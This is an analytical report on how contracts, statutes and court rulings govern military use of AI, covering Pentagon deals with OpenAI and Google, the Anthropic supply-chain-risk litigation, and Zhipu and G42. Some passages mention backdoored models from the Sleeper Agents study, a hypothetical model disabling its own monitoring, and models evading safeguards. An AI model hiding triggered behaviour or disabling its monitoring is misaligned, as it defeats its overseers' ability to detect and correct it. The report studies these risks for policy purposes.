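A contract can permit all lawful purposes in general and still prohibit a particular lawful use. OpenAI's agreement, announced on 28 February 2026, at first prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information only to the extent that existing law did. After what The Intercept (2026) describes as widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on 2 March that prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. If Halden's contract had this clause, the analyst's project would breach it even if a court would have allowed the project.

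The words "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave a gap. An analyst tracking a foreign agent's phone might also record the movements of nearby Americans, and the department could call that incidental. Warren asked whether the eight agreements allow this. OpenAI also says it was assured that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use its services without a new agreement, but the two sentences it quotes from the contract do not include that assurance.

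The weapons clause follows the Pentagon's own rules more closely. It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". As Warren notes, no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, so the clause depends heavily on department policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published text, the only date appears beside Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing, and the wording on human control has none. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, its lawyers could argue that the clause had relaxed too.

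OpenAI relies more on the technical layers. It says it runs its own safety software, serves the models only from the cloud and involves security-cleared engineers and safety researchers. Cloud-only service makes some weapons impractical, because a drone that loses its data link can't use a model in a data centre. It is less of an obstacle to using the models to choose targets from a headquarters with a good connection.

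OpenAI also says that it isn't supplying "guardrails off" models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to contract documents, the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Both accounts can be true, because the documents record a request, and OpenAI could meet it by training a model to help with ordinary military tasks that its public version declines, while still using classifiers to look for surveillance. Such a model would depend more on monitoring and less on trained refusal.

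Google accepted weaker wording. The contract's phrase "should not be used for" reads more like a shared intention than a prohibition, and the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. In the sentence eWeek quotes, "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes after both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a government lawyer could argue that the contract permits mass surveillance as long as a person oversees it. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports a press statement in which a Google spokesperson used a similar phrase.

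Google also agreed to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. This goes further than an "any lawful use" clause because it affects the technical safeguards. Google can still stay out of a programme. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

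xAI reached its own agreement for classified systems in February 2026 and is now part of SpaceX, one of the eight companies on the May list. In July, Warren was still asking how the February terms differed from the later ones. She also wanted to know whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic. Biddle's documents include only one contract for a classified deployment, OpenAI's. It is therefore possible that a company with no published limits has strict ones, or that an amendment has since weakened the limits OpenAI published.

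### Duties that contracts add

Governments can also use contracts to demand more of a supplier, and the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that they should. A buyer can influence how the supplier designs a weapon, whereas a legal review determines whether an army may use it.

Ordinary defence contracts already impose some security duties. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, a developer that receives sensitive but unclassified government information may have to keep it in a separate environment that meets federal standards and report cyber incidents. Flow-down clauses can extend these duties to suppliers. The duties protect the government's data, but the developer's model weights may be stored on other machines. If a thief copied Halden's weights from a commercial server that held no military information, Halden might not have to report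 the theft under these terms.

The Pentagon's newest contract requirements concern the content of a model's answers. In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against what he called "woke AI" in the federal government. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), directed agencies to add compliance terms to every new contract for a large language model and, where practicable, to existing contracts. On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent buyers three templates for adding these terms (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

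The guidance is based on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

If an official believes that a model's output breaks these principles, the department can send the contractor a written notice. The contractor then has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk. Because the terms are material to the contract, the department can act if the contractor fails to make a required correction. Under the budget office's memorandum, it can end the contract for default, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

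Some of this could improve safety. An intelligence analyst is better off with a model that marks uncertain answers as uncertain. Buyers may also request information about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, which they could use to learn about severe dangers even though the guidance is about bias. But a company that sells a product built on another developer's model may have little of this information. The requirements can also extend to subcontractors, so Halden might have to supply documents to a defence contractor it has never dealt with.

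The neutrality requirement is harder to apply. An official might send a notice quoting a model's refusal to profile protesters and calling it an ideological judgment. Halden could answer that the refusal is a safety measure, but the official works for the customer. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon has used the guidance this way. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a related concern that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and deter smaller companies from bidding.

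These rules may not cover the classified networks. The budget office's memorandum exempts "national security systems", as Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI, White House imposes transparency requirements* notes, but it encourages agencies to follow the principles for those systems too. A chatbot that drafts personnel letters could therefore have to meet a truthfulness standard that doesn't apply to a model that sorts intelligence reports.

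Civilian contract terms differ from military ones. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for many federal agencies, first proposed requiring AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", which could have prohibited trained refusals as well as usage policies. GSA dropped that wording from a later draft, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had pressed for changes. The final clause, effective from 19 October, also replaced the "unbiased AI" terms with a duty to use reasonable efforts to make models accurate and objective (Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026)). Suppliers must now notify the government of incidents and changes to a model, and pass certain duties to subcontractors that handle government data (Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026)). A developer that sells one model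 to both a civilian agency and the Pentagon could therefore face two different sets of terms.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, are sponsoring the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would use Pentagon contracts to impose norms on frontier AI risk. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would cover companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some further conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

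Covered companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, how they protect them and whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged them. They would also have to disclose cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

The bill sets two deadlines for reporting new problems. Halden would have 72 hours to report a theft of its model weights after discovering it, compared with 15 days for a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. If Halden's engineers found that the model sometimes disabled its own monitoring, the company would have seven days to report the problem after discovering that it was material. Halden would probably decide for itself whether the problem was material, so it could delay the deadline by continuing to investigate.

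All four 2025 agreements exceed the $100 million threshold if the ceiling counts, but a company might fall below it if only money spent counts. The bill would also not cover a model that the Pentagon downloads without a contract. The reports would go to the Pentagon, not to civilian customers whose models might share the same flaw.

The bill was still a proposal in October 2026. It faces the same January 2027 deadline as the FRONTIER Act, but its sponsors could try to attach it to a defence bill.

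### Contracts in Israel and France

In 2025, Microsoft held an Israeli military customer to the company's ban on mass surveillance. That August, The Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The following month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft's terms of service did not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

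Microsoft could impose the ban because it ran the servers and its contract evidently left it free to act. But its monitoring had not exposed the project. The company said it had respected its customer's privacy and reviewed business records instead of stored content, so it depended on journalists to learn what the unit was doing. The ban also had limited effect because, according to The Guardian, the unit had already moved its data elsewhere. Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity.

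Google and Amazon reportedly have much less freedom under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. An October 2025 investigation by the same three outlets reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if the government violates their terms of service. If so, Google agreed to this term while its public pledge against AI for weapons and some surveillance was still in force. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive military work on weapons or intelligence.

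A no-suspension term like this one goes beyond the American "any lawful use" clause in one respect. Under that clause, a supplier can at least object that a use is illegal, but a supplier that has given up its right to suspend service may have to keep the system running while it argues.

France had a different priority in its contract with Mistral. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the services, and some public research bodies, access to Mistral's models and engineers. The ministry emphasised French control of the infrastructure and data. This control protects the armed forces from the risk that a foreign supplier might cut them off, either by its own choice or on a foreign government's orders.

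The ministry has not published the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral obtained any use restriction. Mistral would need the ministry's permission to run monitoring software or place staff on infrastructure the ministry controls. Many of Mistral's downloadable models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which sets no limits on use, so the ministry would have no restriction to negotiate away for those models.

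### Who should decide which uses to allow

Supporters of "any lawful use" clauses argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide what an army may do. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael's view that "you can’t put the rules and the policies of the United States military" in one company's hands. A commander who plans an operation around a model also needs to know that the supplier won't withdraw it halfway through.

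People who like Anthropic's restrictions also have reason to take the argument seriously. An article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical future president whose AI supplier refuses to support civil rights enforcement or the processing of asylum claims. Anyone who would want that president to overrule or replace the company needs a reason to treat a surveillance ban differently.

Critics reply that the law lags behind what the models can do. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports that after OpenAI changed its contract, its researcher Noam Brown said the original wording had left open "some novel ways that AI could potentially enable legal surveillance". The phone dataset is an example. Before language models, the Pentagon could buy data on the movements of millions of people, but it would have needed a very large staff to profile each of them. Legislators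 had less reason to forbid something so expensive, and a model removes most of that expense.

Equating "lawful" with a decision by elected representatives is also misleading. Hegseth, an appointed official, ordered the clause by memorandum. In daily use, Pentagon lawyers decide what the law permits, often in secret, so the protesters in the example might never learn enough to challenge those decisions in court. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls American regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Its effects may also reach beyond the military, since the Pentagon's purchasing requirements can become de facto rules for the industry (Axios, *AI policy's new power center*, 2026).

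Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* takes a middle position. The Pentagon would keep final authority over lawful use, while safeguards built into the models would serve as a backstop against misuse and error. Democratic institutions would make the decisions about surveillance powers and autonomous weapons.

The case for deferring to the government is stronger for weapons than for AI analysis of purchased data. The Pentagon has a published directive on weapons that Congress can examine, while Congress has not clearly addressed the analysis of purchased data. A contractual ban on that analysis seems justified as a temporary measure, but it is weak when the Pentagon has eight suppliers, because an analyst whose request breaches OpenAI's contract may be able to use another company's model on the same network.

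If Congress required a warrant to search Americans' purchased location data, the analyst would need one whichever model she chose. Without a warrant, her project would be unlawful, and an "any lawful use" clause would no longer permit it.

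## When a government excludes an AI developer as a security risk

In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, to shut its models out of military systems and other contractors' work for the Pentagon. This went further than buying from a rival, which an armed force can do if it dislikes a developer's contract terms. One court set aside the first designation in August, and another upheld the second in September. The September ruling now largely determines what a developer risks by insisting on a use restriction.

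### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on Pentagon records and sworn statements. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a top-secret facility clearance. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed even offensive cyber operations but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

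In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most but kept those two restrictions. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft clauses.

Amodei defended the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that legislators had not written existing law with AI's capabilities in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

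Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February.

Hegseth also made the opposite threat, warning that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defence. The press had reported the threat, and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, confirmed it in a sworn statement to the court describing the meeting. The government did not dispute her description. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has had to decide whether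 the act could force a developer to change its terms or retrain a model.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this ban would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

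Michael then wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close here". On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days.

### The two statutes

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised computer industry exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the defence secretary exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. They define "supply chain risk" in similar but not identical words.

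| | § 3252 (2010) | § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it might do this to | The design, integrity or operation of a national security system | The design, integrity or operation of covered information-technology products |
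| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in different courts. The § 3252 case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco, along with the challenges to the two social media orders. The § 4713 case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The early rulings differed. On 26 March, Lin (2026) suspended the measures before her, while noting that the Pentagon remained free to change suppliers. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus"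 for the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), a description that anticipated their later view of the free speech claim.

### Why Lin set the first designation aside

Michael argued in the memo that Anthropic's terms would give it an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in § 3252. Lin disagreed because she read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that if a supplier became a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly, the limits Congress had put on the secretary's power would mean nothing.

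The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic said in sworn evidence that it could do neither. A model does not change once the company has handed it over, and Anthropic cannot access it or read the Pentagon's prompts. To replace it, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government's lawyers offered no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build a flaw into a future version.

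Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new version, and that nothing in the record suggested its tests would miss such a flaw. Her second answer is stronger legally than technically. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write unsafe code only when a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A determined developer might therefore hide something from a tester. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

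Hegseth also skipped steps that § 3252 and the Pentagon's regulations require. He had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

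The finding of retaliation rests on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government punishment. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. Lin relied on the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded the two restrictions as a supply chain risk in the roughly two years they had been in place.

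The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. The order of events gives this reply some support, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term. But the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and Amodei had published a long essay on AI abuses by democracies in January, so the dates fit either motive. The sentences about the press in Michael's memo are much better evidence of motive, since an official assessing the risk of sabotage would have had little reason to write them.

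Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to answer before it acted, partly because the company could have quickly corrected the mistaken belief about remote access. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not argued it fully enough.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second

At a hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Four months later they ruled for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. A National Law Review article by lawyers who advise contractors shows that much of the decision depended on one verb.

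Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" in § 4713's definition imply that "manipulate" also requires a bad motive. Katsas, writing for the majority, held that people can manipulate a thing without meaning harm. He read the statute as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons. On that reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks.

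The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, and it did not say she had misread § 3252. It held that "adversary" and "subvert" in that older statute suggest hostility, while "any person" and "manipulate" in the newer one do not. The two courts could therefore agree that Anthropic acted in good faith and still reach opposite results.

Henderson relied on the common interpretive rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would limit it to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike.

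Her reading avoids making "maliciously" redundant. If every change to a product's function counts as manipulation, Congress had no need to mention malicious changes separately. The majority can point out that Congress could have reused the 2010 wording but chose different words eight years later. But "any person" may show only that Congress wanted to include disloyal employees and domestic criminals, who are not adversaries in the usual sense.

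The judges also disagreed with Lin about what the evidence meant. She took Michael's continuing negotiations as a sign that he did not really believe Anthropic was dangerous. The majority concluded that the Pentagon was not punishing Amodei for speaking, because it had been willing to keep doing business with the company after years of his advocacy. They found that the contract dispute, not the company's speech, had caused the exclusion. They also accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would do, because checking each military use of Claude separately would have been slow, costly and uncertain. They held that a chance to object afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly.

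Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit. The case was still open in mid-November.

### Can an army depend on a supplier with limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a model that refuses halfway through a rescue leaves soldiers in the same trouble as one an enemy has tampered with. Nobody can determine a model's limits by inspecting its weights, so the buyer must partly trust the developer's account of what it trained the model to do. A unit under attack has no time to call the developer, yet Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission to exceed a restriction.

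In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports much of Trump's agenda, also filed a brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. After that court's April order, acting attorney general Todd Blanche made the same point more bluntly, saying in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that the military needs "full access" to any model it builds into sensitive systems.

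This argument also explains the apparent contradiction in Hegseth's two threats. An unreliable supplier is dangerous because the buyer depends on its excellent product, so Anthropic could be both essential and a danger. Lin thought it inconsistent to call the company one thing one week and the other the next. The two remedies are harder to reconcile, since one would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying the armed forces and the other forbade it from doing so.

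Anthropic can argue that both restrictions made its product more dependable. A manufacturer that knows a part will fail under some load helps the buyer by saying so in the contract. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail and were not a judgment on how the Pentagon runs its operations. The Pentagon cited one occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a military use of Claude. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use, and the record contains no evidence that the company tried to stop it.

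The surveillance restriction has less to do with reliability, since a reliable model would be good at the surveillance Anthropic was trying to prevent. The argument for the restriction is based on civil liberties. People under surveillance would probably never learn of it, so they could not object themselves.

Anthropic's objection to being punished holds whether or not either restriction is wise. A company that publicly criticises a government policy may lose its contract with that government. If it also loses every other customer that deals with the government, its rivals will hesitate to criticise anything. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures could chill professional debate among the people best placed to understand the technology. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with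 a rival's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role.

The Pentagon's reasons for not buying from Anthropic are therefore stronger than its reasons for the designation. Amodei had offered to help remove Claude, so the department could have ended Anthropic's contract under ordinary contract law. The best reply is that Claude is also built into other contractors' products, and ending Anthropic's own contract would not remove it from those. Michael did not raise that problem in his memo, and Lin thought existing rules on subcontractors might deal with it. The D.C. Circuit majority was willing to let Hegseth make a "clean break".

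### What the rulings allow

The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and may forbid contractors to use it in performing their contracts. The ban applies to contractors mainly through a standard clause that prohibits excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". Lawyers writing in the National Law Review point out that this wording is unclear. It may or may not cover a missile maker's payroll software that runs on Claude, for example, and some companies will drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

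The Pentagon is not allowed to punish a contractor for using Claude in unrelated business. The government's lawyers conceded to Judge Lin that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban. Lin also found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had broken the law by cutting off Anthropic on Trump's order. Any agency may still choose another supplier for lawful reasons. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal.

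Neither decision obliges Anthropic to lift its restrictions or retrain Claude. The designations also did not end all cooperation. Lin cites news reports that in April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

The broadest effect may be on other suppliers. The same lawyers warn that a software company could now be a supply chain risk because it can send out updates or suspend customers who do not pay. They are extrapolating, and a designation still requires a finding that exclusion is necessary for national security. But the D.C. Circuit deferred considerably to such a finding, so a supplier would be unwise to count on winning in court.

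### Use restrictions and frontier-risk norms

The dispute concerned two use restrictions. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to stop testing its models for dangerous capabilities, relax the security of its weights or withhold incident reports. Anthropic's exclusion is therefore not evidence that the American government punishes developers for following frontier-risk norms.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still affect them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests as well as forbidden ones, and the majority's definition of manipulation has no exception for safety. Suppose Halden trains its model not to write self-spreading malicious code, because its published safety framework lists large-scale cyberattacks as a severe danger, and the refusal blocks an authorised operation by a military cyber unit. If Halden declines to supply a version without the refusal, the Pentagon could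 argue that Halden's training manipulated the product in the same sense that Anthropic's did.

Officials would have little reason to object if a developer refused to help design pathogens, because no lawful American programme needs that help. They would have more reason to object to a refusal of offensive cyber work, which the armed forces do every day. Anthropic avoided this conflict by allowing such operations in its military usage policy. A developer that wants to keep a cyber safeguard for every customer now has to consider that the Pentagon might call the company a supply chain risk.

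The facts before the two courts also leave some doubt about how far training was the issue. Lin described the restrictions in the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, while the D.C. Circuit majority relied on limits that Anthropic had trained into Claude. Both can be partly right, since the version of Claude for national security customers had some safety training as well as contract terms. But if a contract term alone is not manipulation, a developer might reduce its legal risk by putting its restrictions only in the contract, where a customer can ignore them much more easily than if they were trained into the model.

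### Zhipu and the Entity List

Governments usually exclude foreign developers by refusing to supply them. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, signed the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added it and several subsidiaries to the Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send them American goods, software or technology. The department's stated reason was that they had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

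The department did not publish its evidence. The PLA's October 2024 notice seeking Zhipu's GLM models became public only later, and it provides little evidence of what Zhipu itself did.

A listing still allows some contact on safety. American export rules do not cover published research, so Zhipu's engineers may read and use any published method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. They can also attend the same conferences as their American counterparts. The rules also exempt some technology that companies share while writing technical standards. But an American developer might need a licence to share unpublished technical methods. This complicates safety work because developers often have good reason to keep the most useful material private. For example, a developer that discovers a new way to defeat a model's safeguards has reason to tell other developers before it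 tells the public.

Caution probably isolates a listed company more than the rules do. Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of the effect. Customers with no military business began to worry within weeks, and law firms advised contractors to reconsider their ties to the company. An American laboratory that gains little commercially from talking to Zhipu has even less reason to pay lawyers to work out what it may say.

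It is hard to find any effect of the listing on Zhipu's own safety practice. None of the Chinese signatories, including Zhipu, fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and most of them were not on the Entity List for their AI work. The listing did not stop Zhipu's business either. The company released GLM-4.5 with downloadable weights in July 2025 and sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

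Zhipu has little room to negotiate its removal from the US list. A listed company can request removal, but the committee of officials that decides must agree unanimously, whereas a majority is enough to add a company. The published reason for the listing did not mention safety, so Zhipu has no grounds to expect that better testing or a published safety framework would get it off the list.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

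The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, which Congress ordered in a defence act for 2021. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from contracting directly with listed companies, and a ban on buying their products through third parties takes effect a year later. Tencent, which develops large models but has not signed the Seoul commitments, has been on the list since January 2025 and calls its inclusion a mistake.

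The law covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion. One criterion is affiliation with China's industry ministry, including through research partnerships. The ministry's think tank, CAICT, runs China's voluntary safety commitments. Under a literal reading of the law, a joint safety project with CAICT could help put a Chinese developer on an American military list. The Pentagon has given no sign of using safety work this way, and it would also have to show that the developer contributes to the defence industry. Still, a cautious company might prefer a different partner for its safety research.

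On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, making it harder for the Pentagon to put companies on the list without warning. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the decision normally requires the Pentagon to tell such a company of its plans, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The judges left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsiders, and the ruling has not yet changed any other company's status.

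Five weeks later the same court accepted that Anthropic, an American company, could have its hearing after the government acted. Hegseth's finding that the matter was urgent may explain the difference. If so, a secretary who wants to act before a hearing has a strong incentive to find that a matter is urgent.

### G42 and its security conditions

The Emirati developer G42 avoided being put on the US Entity List. In January 2024 the chairman of a US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider listing it because of its Chinese connections. G42 was already promising to phase out Chinese hardware, and its investment arm sold its stakes in Chinese companies soon afterwards. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that included security assurances to the US and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale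 to G42 of advanced chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

These conditions are mostly meant to keep American technology away from China. They overlap with frontier-risk norms in one way, because the controls that stop people from diverting chips or entering a data centre without permission also help protect model weights. As far as the governments have disclosed, the conditions do not require G42 to test whether its models could assist work on pathogens or lead to loss of control.

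G42 has made such promises separately, by signing the Seoul commitments and publishing a safety policy. The policy came out in February 2025, when several other signatories were publishing theirs ahead of a summit in Paris, so American pressure may not have been the reason for it. G42's dependence on Microsoft may have encouraged it, and so may a wish to look respectable to customers in general.

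### When exclusion gives leverage

G42 changed its conduct while the United States could still withhold something it wanted, and it received chips and investment in return. Zhipu had already lost access by the time it learned of the decision, and it could turn to Chinese suppliers and investors. The United States can still have leverage over a company it has already listed if the company knows how to get off the list, but American officials have not told Zhipu how.

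The G42 approach also has limits with Chinese developers. The UAE government was willing to let G42 choose American technology over Chinese. Beijing would be unlikely to let Zhipu make a similar choice, and China's National Intelligence Law would make any promise to refuse military or intelligence work hard to believe. Safety conditions might be easier to agree on, because a Chinese developer could publish test results or let outsiders examine a model without defying its government.

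In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon used its leverage against a use restriction. Hegseth told the company exactly what it had to do to avoid the designation, and it refused. If all the measures had stood, the estimated cost was billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller developer might have given in. The Pentagon could use the same kind of threat to enforce a frontier-risk norm, for example by excluding any supplier that fails to secure its model weights. Even Henderson's narrower reading of § 4713 might allow that exclusion, since a real saboteur could tamper with poorly guarded weights.

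## Whether the armed forces' own testing rules reach model developers

The armed forces can push a developer to meet a standard by threatening to exclude it, but only if they have a standard that applies to models. They wrote most of their testing rules for finished weapons and addressed them to their own officers and officials. The company that trained the model inside a weapon may be several contracts away from anyone who has to obey those rules.

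### Who has to test under Directive 3000.09

The first version of Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive listed coding errors and enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of failure. So the Pentagon already knew that trouble at a distant supplier could make a weapon fail, but it made its own staff responsible for preventing such failures. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps that arrangement.

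Senior officials, including under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The programme office, which buys a weapon and manages its development, has to show them that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Commanders and operators must use the weapon with care and within the law of war.

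According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons, if any, the reviewers have rejected.

The update the president ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September. One aim of his memorandum, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". On 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. No new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text still appears to apply.

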